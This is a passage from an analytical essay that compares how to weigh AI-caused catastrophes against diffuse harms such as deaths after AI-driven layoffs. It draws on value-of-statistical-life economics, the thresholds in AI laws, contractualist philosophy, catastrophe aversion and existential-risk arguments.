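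0.0015 × $14.1 million = $21,150.

Few people who have just lost their wages could pay that much.

### Where the method stops working

Willingness to pay depends on income. HHS assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to earnings. Read literally, this assumption implies that a layoff that halved a worker's income would also halve the value of protecting that worker. US agencies avoid this result by using one national average for everyone.

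International comparisons are harder. In a country with a tenth of American income, the same rule gives a VSL of $1.4 million, so 10,000 deaths there would count the same as 1,000 in the United States. If an American company's AI system replaced call-centre workers in both countries, and the job losses led to the same number of deaths in each, the rule would value the American deaths ten times as highly.

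The VSL also applies only to small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $5 million to avoid a 1 in 2 risk, because most people do not have $5 million. Many people would not accept certain death for any sum.

An unlikely catastrophe can still be a small risk to each person, as in the earlier example of a country with 100,000 expected deaths from either a sudden disaster or a slightly higher death rate. The VSL gives the same total for both:

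100,000 × $14.1 million = $1.41 trillion.

But this method adds up what people would each pay to protect themselves. A person who pays for a safer car assumes the hospitals will stay open and the rest of the family will survive. Nobody can infer from that purchase what the same person would pay to prevent the deaths of 10 million people at once.

Adding up the value of individual lives stops making sense when everyone would die. At $14.1 million each, the lives of 8 billion people total about $113 quadrillion, roughly 230 times the world's wealth. That is more than anyone could pay, and no one would survive an extinction to spend it. The total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

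### Two prices for human extinction

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, nevertheless put a monetary value on extinction in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. To compare scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, they used economic damage as a rough measure of how severe and lasting each would be.

The estimated cost of extinction, $543.5 trillion, is the average of two figures. The first is a 2004 estimate of $600 trillion by the legal scholar and judge Richard Posner, who used a value of only $50,000 per life. The second is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, included on the grounds that extinction would destroy all of it.

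Both inputs are questionable. Dividing $600 trillion by $50,000 gives 12 billion lives, about 50% more than the number of people alive, and Stix and colleagues do not explain the difference. Total wealth measures what people own, not how much they value their lives. Divided among 8 billion people, it comes to about $61,000 each.

A value of $50,000 is also very low, even for the world as a whole. Economic output per person worldwide is about a sixth of the American level, so adjusting the HHS figure for income would give a global VSL of roughly $2.3 million, 46 times Posner's value.

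It would be a mistake to compare the Playbook's price with a diffuse harm valued in the usual way:

$543.5 trillion ÷ $14.1 million ≈ 39 million deaths.

On these numbers, a harm that killed 39 million Americans over many years would be as bad as the end of humanity. The result comes entirely from using a low value for one harm and a high value for the other.

The Playbook's methods also vary between scenarios. Stix and colleagues used Posner's $50,000 again for a pandemic that kills 2 to 2.8 billion people, which gave $100–140 trillion. They priced decades of economic dislocation at $16.7 trillion, the value of a 15% fall in world output, without adding any deaths. For one diffuse harm, in which AI email assistants gradually make people more anxious, they estimated a cost of $6.3 billion a year. That figure covers only the medical costs of 2.74 million more Americans with anxiety disorders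 and excludes the distress itself.

These shortcuts mattered less in the Playbook than they would in a budget, because Stix and colleagues were sorting scenarios into broad classes on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the cost. Extinction would be at the top with any plausible value. They also acknowledged that economic damage may not be the perfect measure and invited others to improve on it.

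### The ratios implied by AI thresholds

Many AI laws and frameworks set both a death threshold and a financial one. Dividing the financial threshold by the number of deaths gives an amount of money per death to compare with the value of a statistical life (VSL).

| Document | Financial threshold | Number of victims | Dollars per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million |
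| MIT-led severity scale | $100 billion | 1 million | $100,000 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Hundreds of billions | Thousands | Of the order of $100 million |

OpenAI's wording is too loose to give a precise ratio. Damage of $200 billion and 2,000 victims would give $100 million per victim, but other readings give from about $20 million to several hundred million. SB 53 and OpenAI also count serious injuries, so their ratios are not strictly prices per death.

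The thresholds are separate triggers, and none of these ratios is intended as a price on a life. California's legislators could choose their thresholds without believing that $1 billion in property damage was exactly as bad as 50 deaths. They may have wanted round numbers that would exclude ordinary accidents and business losses.

Still, the highest ratio is about 1,000 times the lowest, and this affects which harms qualify. The MIT-led scale sets its top level at $100 billion or a million deaths, but $100 billion is equivalent to only about 7,100 deaths at the HHS value, or 43,000 at the rough global value of $2.3 million. A slow harm that killed 500,000 people could therefore miss the top level on deaths, while a purely financial loss worth far less would reach it. Under OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, deaths would count as severe well before an equivalent financial loss did, since 2,000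 deaths are equivalent to about $28 billion at the HHS value.

### Objections to pricing lives

Lisa Heinzerling, the best-known critic of the method, objects mainly that it violates people's rights. The law does not let a company kill a known person because the profit exceeds the value of the victim's life. Yet a regulator who relies on the VSL may let the company expose thousands of people to a pollutant that will kill some of them, for much the same reason. Heinzerling argued that if it is wrong to kill someone for profit, not knowing the victim's name does not make it acceptable.

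Defenders of the VSL answer that people could not live under a ban on every risk of death, since even driving to work puts pedestrians in slight danger. Regulators therefore have to decide which risks to allow. Because their budgets are limited, they also have to choose between ways of saving lives, whether or not they set an explicit price.

That answer works well when a government chooses between safety programmes, but less well when one group profits from a risk to another. Suppose automation brings companies an extra $20 billion a year and the resulting layoffs kill 1,000 people. The gains exceed the $14.1 billion value of the deaths, so the automation would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But the laid-off workers had no chance to refuse the risk and received nothing for it, whereas the roofer in the wage study received $1,000 for accepting one. EPA accepts that cost-benefit analysis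 is only one input into a decision and usually needs to be supplemented with information about who gains and who loses.

In *Priceless* (2004), Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected more broadly that life and health have no meaningful price and that dollar figures make moral choices look technical. The objection has some merit, as the Playbook's $543.5 trillion figure shows. But leaving deaths out of the dollar total is also risky, because officials may then compare a precise cost to industry with a benefit that has no number. EPA's new practice invites that comparison, although the agency's stated reason is scientific uncertainty, not a belief that life is priceless.

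People who reject putting a price on deaths can still compare AI's harms with one another. If job loss causes 1,000 deaths and the expected toll of an engineered pandemic is also 1,000, multiplying both by $14.1 million doesn't change the comparison. A price is needed only to weigh deaths against something else, such as the cost of preventing them.

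## Whether it matters how deaths are spread across people and events

Comparing harms by expected deaths gives every death the same weight, regardless of who dies or how many others die at the same time. One objection is that statistical victims have a weaker claim to protection than identified ones. Another is that one event with many deaths is worse than the same number of deaths in separate events, a view called *catastrophe aversion*.

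The objection about statistical victims gives little reason to treat AI disasters differently from deaths after layoffs, because no one can identify the victims of either beforehand. Catastrophe aversion is a stronger reason, but mainly because large disasters have further effects, such as overwhelmed hospitals, which a government can count directly.

### Do people really favour identified victims?

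An identified victim usually differs from a statistical one in several ways. A trapped miner has a known face and family, is almost certain to die without help, and may be the only person in danger. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) examined four possible causes of the preference for identified victims and found most support for the proportion of people at risk who can be saved. Rescuing the miner saves everyone at risk, while a safety rule that prevents one death among 100,000 miners saves 0.001% of them.

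Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tried to isolate the effect of identifying a victim. In a laboratory study, participants were more willing to compensate people who had lost money if the recipients had already been drawn than if the draw was still to come. In a field study, people gave more to a housing charity if it had already selected the family that would benefit. Participants in both studies learned nothing personal about the recipients, so vivid details could not explain the difference.

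Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that people who had been taught about the identifiable victim effect gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell.

Later research has cast doubt on how large the effect is. A 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The largest experiment, with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed these results to account for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and estimated the correlation at 0.002. They also ran their own version of the experiment by Small and colleagues and failed to reproduce the effect.

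*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the blog Replication Index, warns that the statistical method behind such reanalyses can pull an estimate towards zero even if there is a real effect. But some attempts to repeat the original experiments have also failed, and those do not depend on that method. In 2005, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people would give more to one identified sick child than to a group of eight. A later study of 1,835 Americans found no such difference. However, participants could offer at most $5 of imaginary money, and many offered all of it, which may have hidden a small effect.

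Identifying a victim may affect people's emotions more than their actions. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, pictures and descriptions of children affected participants' emotions, but did not clearly change their willingness to donate in three studies and reduced it in a fourth. Findings about donations also may not carry over to politics, since experiments on support for public policies have generally found statistics more persuasive than a single victim.

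A bias towards identified victims may not explain the narrow scope of AI safety laws. Even a large and reliable bias would not show that statistical victims deserve less, because it would only describe how people react.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Some philosophers think there are principled reasons to treat the two kinds of victim differently. Many of them start from *contractualism*, a theory developed mainly by T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is right only if the person acting could justify it to everyone it affects. On this view, the strongest individual complaint decides whether the act is right, and weaker complaints do not add up to outweigh it.

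It is less clear what counts as a complaint when nobody knows who will suffer. The philosopher Johann Frick proposed a test case in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), which Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, examines in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
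- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the doctors know.

Vaccines 2 and 3 would each lead to about 1,000 deaths. A contractualist who judges by the losses that result, an approach called *ex post*, would choose vaccine 1, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick instead judges by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives each child an expected value of 8, and vaccine 2 gives:

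0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

Frick would choose vaccine 2 because it is the better prospect for every child. If a child died under vaccine 2, the government could tell the parents that it had done what was best for their child, given what it knew, but it could not say this to the 1,000 families whose children were certain to die under vaccine 3. Frick's approach therefore gives identified victims priority, even if the number of deaths is the same. Frick's chapter in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, applies this reasoning to the choice between treating people who have HIV and preventing new infections.

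The philosopher Caspar Hare reached a similar conclusion about risk in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, arguing that people should do what is expectedly best for everybody. Hare's chapter in the collection addresses cases where chance plays a part in who dies, so there may be no fact about which people would have lived had the government acted differently. Suppose a state refuses to extend health insurance for laid-off workers and 100 more of them die than otherwise would have. It may not be true of any particular worker who died that the extension would have saved them, but the toll is still 100 additional deaths.

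Rüger's main objection is that Frick's approach makes too much depend on ignorance. In one of Rüger's examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You can let him shoot at one box, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people behind it. A disfigured hostage's life is worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism tells you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one in the weak box:

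- Shooting at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62.
- Shooting at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52.

Frick's approach now favours killing the person in the weak box, although the only change is that you cannot see who it is. Rüger finds it implausible that painting the glass could make this acceptable, and that seems right.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to avoid this problem by asking whether the victim's fate is already settled. In one case, from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, a government trying to stop a deadly pathogen must either cause a man in Florida to lose his leg or release dust over California that will kill exactly one of its 40 million people, someone with a genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who has the predisposition, but that person is certain to die, so Steuwer counts their complaint at full strength. If a truly random roulette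 wheel chose the victim instead, no Californian would face more than a 1 in 40 million risk, and Steuwer would permit the release.

Some deaths after layoffs are settled in advance, and others depend on chance. One worker may have an undiagnosed heart condition that would make losing a job fatal, while another may die only because a heart attack happens far from a hospital. A rule that gave these workers different claims to protection would be almost impossible to apply, since officials would rarely know which worker was which. That is a good reason for lawmakers to recognize a claim in both cases.

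### What this means for AI disasters and layoffs

None of these approaches gives a general reason to put catastrophes ahead of diffuse harms. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of 10 million deaths and a diffuse toll of 100,000 deaths over a decade both gave each person about a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying, if everyone shared the risk equally. Nobody could name the victims of either harm in advance, so Frick's approach would treat a person's complaints against the two harms as equally strong.

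If all the diffuse deaths fell on a tenth of the population, such as people whose jobs AI had replaced, each of them would have about a 1 in 100 chance of dying from these harms over the decade. Their complaint would then be ten times as strong as anyone's complaint about the catastrophe. They might also gain less from AI than other people, which would make the risk harder to justify to them.

Judging by results favours preventing the diffuse harm even more, because it is almost certain to kill someone, while the catastrophe has a 99% chance of killing nobody. Steuwer, who does not favour this approach, suggests that its defenders should discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that nobody is harmed. The complaint about the diffuse harm would then keep nearly all its strength, while the complaint about the catastrophe would keep only 1%. Applied strictly, this method ignores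 the possibility that the catastrophe kills 10 million people, which seems a serious flaw.

It could also rule out ordinary activities, such as building a motorway. Somebody will almost certainly die on a new motorway, and that person's complaint is stronger than any driver's complaint about a longer journey without it. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles in effect add up harms, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

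Contractualists have tried to repair both approaches. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people finally suffer and the risks they have to live under. A worker could then object to years of insecurity as well as to an early death. The ex ante approach also has difficulty with compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging a practice only by people's prospects beforehand cannot explain why society owes anything to the people the practice later harms. If that is right, a government could not refuse to help laid-off workers just because automation had seemed to improve everyone's prospects.

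### Headaches and deaths

Contractualists resist adding up complaints because doing so can produce unpleasant results. Few people would let one person die of a treatable illness to spare any number of strangers a mild headache. In a case of Scanlon's, which Steuwer retells, a worker called Jones is receiving agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to help is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people would help Jones, even if it disappointed many millions of viewers.

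The argument that many trivial harms should not outweigh a serious one does not carry over to diffuse risks of death. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death may look as trivial as a headache, but such risks come true for some people, whereas no viewer loses more than 15 minutes of football. In Otsuka's dust case, 40 million tiny risks add up to the death of one actual Californian. For 100 million people, an added risk of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000 actual deaths a year.

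Averages can hide this difference. Suppose each of those 10,000 people loses 30 years of life. Spread across the whole population, the loss is:

10,000 × 30 years ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.003 years, or about 26 hours per person.

Suppose AI caused one person in every 10,000 to die 30 years early and did not shorten anyone else's life. Reporting this as an average loss of about 26 hours per person would make the harm sound minor. Doubts about whether many minor harms, such as headaches, can add up to a serious one would apply only if everyone lost 26 hours.

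Some diffuse harms of AI may be more like the interrupted match. If automated customer service wasted ten minutes of everyone's time each month, a person could reasonably deny that the total annoyance was ever as bad as one death. Philosophers who defend *partial aggregation* let harms add up to outweigh another harm only if they are roughly as serious, so many broken legs might outweigh a death but headaches never could. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that even a theory based on individual complaints can accept partial aggregation. Deaths after layoffs could easily be weighed together against deaths in a pandemic, since the two harms are the same for the person who dies.

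### Giving extra weight to large disasters

Analysts have often expressed catastrophe aversion by raising the number of deaths in an event to a power:

social cost of an event = *N^a*

*N* is the number of deaths and *a* is the exponent. If *a* is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If *a* is greater than 1, a large event counts for more than the same number of separate deaths. With *a* = 1.2, one event that kills 10,000 people has a cost of:

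10,000^1.2 ≈ 63,000.

Ten thousand separate deaths count as 10,000 in total, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. The single event is therefore about 6.3 times as bad. The table shows how much each death in an event counts compared with a death on its own.

| Exponent | 100 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 25 |
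| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 million |

A small change in the exponent makes a large difference at the scale of an AI catastrophe. The 1% chance of 10 million deaths and the 100,000 separate deaths have the same expected death toll, but raising the exponent from 1 to 1.2 makes the 1% chance about 25 times as bad as the separate deaths.

That ratio depends on what counts as an event. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define a catastrophe risk by how widely the total number of deaths could vary, without requiring the deaths to share a cause, a place or a moment. If analysts applied the exponent to the decade's total, the slow deaths would gain weight too:

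- Diffuse harm: 100,000^1.2 = 1,000,000.
- Catastrophe: 0.01 × 10,000,000^1.2 ≈ 2,500,000.

The catastrophe would then be only 2.5 times as bad. Even if California's SB 53 covered both kinds of harm, the dispute over the words "a single incident" could therefore recur over how to calculate the harms.

Deaths from job loss are spread across many people, but their total could also vary widely, because every worker's risk depends partly on how fast AI advances. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes enough job loss to kill a million people over the decade, and otherwise job loss from AI kills nobody. The expected toll is again 100,000, but with the same exponent the weighted toll is about 1.6 million.

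### Societal risk curves

British and Dutch regulators have used a related method for hazards such as chemical plants. They draw a *societal risk curve*, or FN curve, which shows how often accidents are likely to kill at least a given number of people. They then compare the curve with a line marking the highest tolerable frequency for accidents of each size.

The slope of that line determines how strict the rule is for large accidents. Suppose the rule allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years. With a slope of 1, which is close to British practice, it would allow one with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years. With a slope of 2, which Dutch guidelines have used, the limit would be once in 100,000 years. Rheinberger and Treich treat a slope greater than 1 as a sign of catastrophe aversion.

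The method can favour the more dangerous of two plants, because a plant fails if its curve crosses the line at any point. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and one plant's only possible accident would kill 100 people once in 9,000 years. That is slightly too often, so the plant fails, although it would kill an average of only one person every 90 years. A second plant could have accidents that kill 1, 10 and 100 people, each just within the limit, and pass while killing an average of one person every 36 years. Rheinberger and Treich object that such rules lack a sound theoretical basis.

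Regulators could draw a societal risk curve for AI-assisted pandemics or cyberattacks, though the frequencies would be largely guesswork. The curve would not show deaths from job loss, because those deaths don't happen in distinct accidents that can be plotted.

### Are people averse to catastrophe?

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public appeared to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, a preference known as catastrophe aversion. Most experiments since then suggest the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 showed people preferring the risk of a large loss of life to the same expected number of deaths in smaller losses, 3 showed catastrophe aversion and 3 were mixed.

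In a study of the London Underground, 222 people compared 25–30 deaths in one accident with the same number in separate accidents. 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20% thought the single accident was. A study of road accidents estimated that an accident's weight is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84. By that estimate, an event with 10,000 deaths would count for less than a quarter as much as 10,000 separate deaths. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death, but officials were evenly divided.

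Some studies, however, have found catastrophe aversion. One found it towards nuclear power, a hazard that people dread and cannot control. Another found it among 22 senior French officials, who may have been thinking about their own responsibility for local safety. The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options described lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain. When they described deaths, 78% chose to gamble on saving everybody, although the outcomes were the same in both versions.

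People may accept large disasters partly because they are numb to large numbers and find it hard to feel that 1,000 deaths are ten times as bad as 100. That would be a poor reason to give an AI catastrophe less weight. Most of the studies also involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and all the choices were hypothetical, so they provide little evidence about disasters that could destabilise a country. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. A person could agree with him and still think that 30 deaths on the Underground are no worse in one event than spread across several.

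### Keeney's conflict between equal risk and catastrophe aversion

A desire for fairness may explain some of the results. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion. The simplest example has two people, Ann and Ben, and an expected toll of one death.

| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
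|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is the fixed victim | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin chooses which of them dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One coin decides for both together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Keeney's result concerns the first two rows. Most people would find separate coins fairer than condemning Ann. But the separate coins create a 25% chance that both die, and a catastrophe-averse person should dislike that. With an exponent of 1.2, the fixed victim has a cost of 1, and the separate coins have a cost of:

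0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2^1.2 ≈ 1.07.

The formula therefore favours condemning Ann. It would favour the separate coins only if 2^*a* were less than 2, so *a* must be less than 1. Anyone who always prefers to equalise independent risks must count two deaths together as less than twice as bad as one.

The conflict depends on the risks being independent. If a single coin flip determines which of the two dies, they face equal risks and cannot both die, which meets both goals. But governments can seldom arrange for one person's death to guarantee another's survival. Laid-off workers' heart attacks and strokes are closer to separate coin flips, while an engineered pandemic is closer to the last row, where everyone lives or dies together.

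Keller and Sarin tested the conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding a very high death toll. They described an imaginary island where 100 people faced a fatal disease and had a limited amount of serum. Sharing it equally would give everyone a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would cut their risk to 5% but leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Both plans had an expected toll of ten deaths, and the unequal plan was slightly less likely to produce a very high toll. All but one of the 53 participants chose to share the serum equally.

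Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people prefer one certain death or independent risks with the same expected number of deaths. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked 118 participants to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each person. The independent risks had a 26% chance of killing two or more people, and 100 participants preferred the single certain death. They may not have seen that option as unfair because nobody knew who the victim would be. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

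People may also care about equality after the event. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish equality of risk from equality in who dies. Ann and Ben face equal risks in the last two rows of the table, but only a shared coin ensures that either both live or both die. Schelling gave the example of a family that must travel when one of four aircraft has an unknown defect. Flying together doesn't change each person's chance of survival, but it nearly removes the chance that some will have to mourn the others. The US president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

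For AI, a concern for equal risk can conflict with catastrophe aversion. A pandemic might expose almost everyone, while deaths from job loss would fall mainly on people whose work AI had replaced. A concern for equal risk would therefore give extra weight to the deaths from job loss, even though catastrophe aversion would give it to the pandemic.

### Why might a disaster deserve extra weight?

*Overwhelmed services* are the most concrete reason. If a disaster injures 10,000 people in a city whose hospitals can treat 2,000, some will die who would have lived if the injuries had been spread over a year. These extra deaths can be added to the toll directly, and using an exponent as well would count them twice. If they were the only reason for an exponent of 1.2, a disaster that killed 10,000 people outright would have to cause about 53,000 more deaths to justify it. That might happen if it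 destroyed a country's food supply, but not after most disasters of that size.

The exponent is also a poor guide to how well services would cope, which depends as much on the speed and location of the harm as on the number of deaths. Ten thousand deaths in one city might overwhelm its hospitals, whereas the same number across a continent might not. A sudden wave of layoffs could exhaust a state's unemployment fund without killing anyone at first.

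Social breakdown is a stronger reason to treat very large disasters differently, because a country that lost a tenth of its people at once might stop functioning. The harm could rise sharply beyond some point that nobody can identify in advance. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. But these are further deaths and losses, which an analyst can estimate with a wide range. Raising an event's death toll to the power of 1.2 would give extra weight to an accident with 100 deaths, which threatens no country's survival, and might still give too little weight to a disaster that caused a government to collapse.

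*Fear* harms even people who are never in danger. After a terrorist attack, millions may sleep badly or avoid public transport. This harm can also be counted separately, but it would have to be large to justify the exponent. For a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the exponent adds 53,000 deaths, worth about $750 billion at the American value of a statistical life. The average American would have to be willing to pay about $2,200 to avoid the fear caused by that one disaster. Fear can also arise without a disaster, since many people who never lose a job to AI may spend years worrying that they will.

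A government also has to decide how to respond to mistaken fears. If people greatly overestimate a danger, honest information may help them more than costly protection. Their distress in the meantime is real, but it should not change the estimate of how many people will die.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) explain strong reactions to some accidents differently. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, they argue that no formula based only on the number of deaths is adequate, because an accident can signal future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it changed the American nuclear industry because it suggested that the reactors were less safe than people had thought.

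The same reasoning supports the state laws' requirement that developers report even one death caused by a model that has escaped their control. Such a death should raise the estimated probability of future disasters rather than count as some arbitrary number of deaths. Diffuse harms can also be warnings. If mortality rose among the first groups of workers displaced by AI, those deaths would suggest that more could follow as automation spread.

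Once an analyst has counted the later deaths, the damage to society, the fear and the information about future risks, any extra weight given to deaths in a disaster must come from the belief that deaths are worse simply because they happen together. If harm is calculated as the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.2, the last of 10,000 deaths in a disaster counts about 7.6 times as much as a death alone, although that person loses no more than someone who dies alone.

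This belief also has odd effects when applied to a country's total deaths. Preventing a laid-off worker's death would be worth more in a year when an unrelated earthquake had killed 10,000 people. Economists call it *non-separability* when the value of a policy depends on people it does not affect. Rheinberger and Treich report that many scholars consider this a problem, and conclude that it is unclear whether society should be averse to catastrophe at all. If catastrophe aversion is only a way of allowing for a disaster's later effects, it is better to estimate those effects directly. The estimates can then be checked, and the same effects can be included when a slow harm causes them.

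## Permanent loss, and slow harms that add up to catastrophe

If a disaster killed everyone, no later generations would exist. For anyone who counts those future lives, their loss is a far stronger reason to put catastrophes first than catastrophe aversion is.

But this reason applies only to losses that humanity never recovers from, which leaves out most of the disasters that would meet the thresholds in AI safety laws. The same reason could also apply to some slow harms. Several researchers have argued that AI could gradually push society into an irreversible collapse or loss of human control. Their account of how the harm would build up is more convincing than their account of why it would be permanent.

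### The last 1%

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

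With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the remaining 1% would add 80 million deaths. If only people alive today count, the first difference is 99 times as large as the second. Future people reverse the order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated how many there could be if the Earth supported a billion people for a billion years. With a lifespan of about 100 years, that gives:

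1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10^16 lives.

That is more than a million future lives for each person now alive, and it leaves out any settlement of space.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

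Both definitions cover more than extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a totalitarian government that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery. Another example is a war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges.

People living through a loss can't be sure it is permanent. A global dictatorship might look unshakeable but fall after ten years. If an existential catastrophe must actually destroy most of the future's value, that dictatorship was not an existential catastrophe, though nobody living under it could have known that. Greaves therefore also considers defining such a catastrophe by the loss of *expected* value, which depends on how likely recovery looks at the time. Governments have to act before they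 know how events will turn out, so they can only use a definition based on expected value.

### Three premises

The argument for putting extinction ahead of diffuse harms depends on three premises:

1. Future lives count, including the lives of people who may never exist.
2. People today can change the probability of extinction.
3. Even a tiny change in that probability can justify a choice if enough is at stake.

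Many philosophers doubt the first premise. On a *person-affecting* view, roughly, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. Extinction would then be terrible mainly because it killed 8 billion people. Greaves mentions two other reasons for doubt. Some people think preventing suffering is far more important than creating happiness, and some think humans do more harm to animals than good to one another.

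Bostrom answers that extinction would be a special loss on other views too. It would end projects that span generations, such as science and the search for a fairer society, and people may have a duty to pass on what they inherited. These are good reasons to think extinction worse than 8 billion deaths, but they don't show how much worse. Someone who is merely unsure whether future people count would still put the loss well above 8 billion deaths. If each future life counted for a thousandth of a present one, Bostrom's total would equal 10 trillion present lives.

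The objection to the second premise is that nobody can observe whether a policy has lowered the probability of something that has never happened. Distant consequences are also unpredictable. In an example from Greaves, helping a stranger across the road leads, through a long chain of accidents, to a totalitarian takeover a century later. But refusing to help could do the same, so the two possibilities cancel out. Some safeguards have more predictable effects. Checking orders for synthetic DNA makes an engineered pandemic harder, and it is difficult to think of an equally likely way it would make one easier. This answer to the objection is weaker for broad measures, such as slowing AI research in one country, because experts disagree about whether they would raise or lower the risk.

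The third premise has the strangest consequences. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives:

10^16 × 0.00000001 = 100,000,000.

A government that took this literally would let a million laid-off workers die to reduce risk by an amount too small to detect. Estimates of such tiny probabilities are also unreliable. As Bostrom himself notes, the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis may be much greater than the probability it produces.

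Defenders can reply that the case for preventing AI catastrophes doesn't need such small numbers. In 2013, Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for all existential risks this century as fairly typical among people who had studied them, though the estimates relied heavily on subjective judgment. If a safeguard cut a 1% risk to 0.9%, the reduction would be 1 in 1,000, which is not a strange probability for a regulator to act on. Bostrom also proposed prioritizing existential risk as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle. The reply works if there is real evidence that the safeguard would reduce the risk that much. If the 0.1 percentage points are a guess, multiplying them by 10^16 makes the expected benefit look large without adding any evidence for it.

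### How future lives change the comparison

Suppose that job loss caused by AI is certain to kill 50 million people worldwide over 20 years, and that AI also creates a 0.1% chance of extinction. The table shows how the comparison depends on the number of future people counted. The middle row is based on births continuing at about 130 million a year, close to the current rate.

| Future people counted | Lives lost in an extinction | Expected loss at 0.1% | Compared with 50 million deaths |
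|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 billion | 8 million | About a sixth |
| Those born in the next 320 years | 50 billion | 50 million | Equal |
| Bostrom's 10^16 | 10^16 | 10 trillion | 200,000 times as large |

The expected loss from extinction exceeds the toll from job loss once we count about three centuries of future births, so the argument doesn't require a billion-year future, but it does depend on humanity surviving other dangers. If every later century brought a 20% chance of extinction from another cause, humanity would last about four more full centuries on average, with about 52 billion births. The expected loss would then be about 60 million lives, only slightly more than the toll from job loss.

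People who think the world is very dangerous therefore have less reason to value the distant future, unless they expect the danger to pass. Bostrom argues that it might, because a more advanced civilisation could spread beyond one planet, would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and should be better at foreseeing threats.

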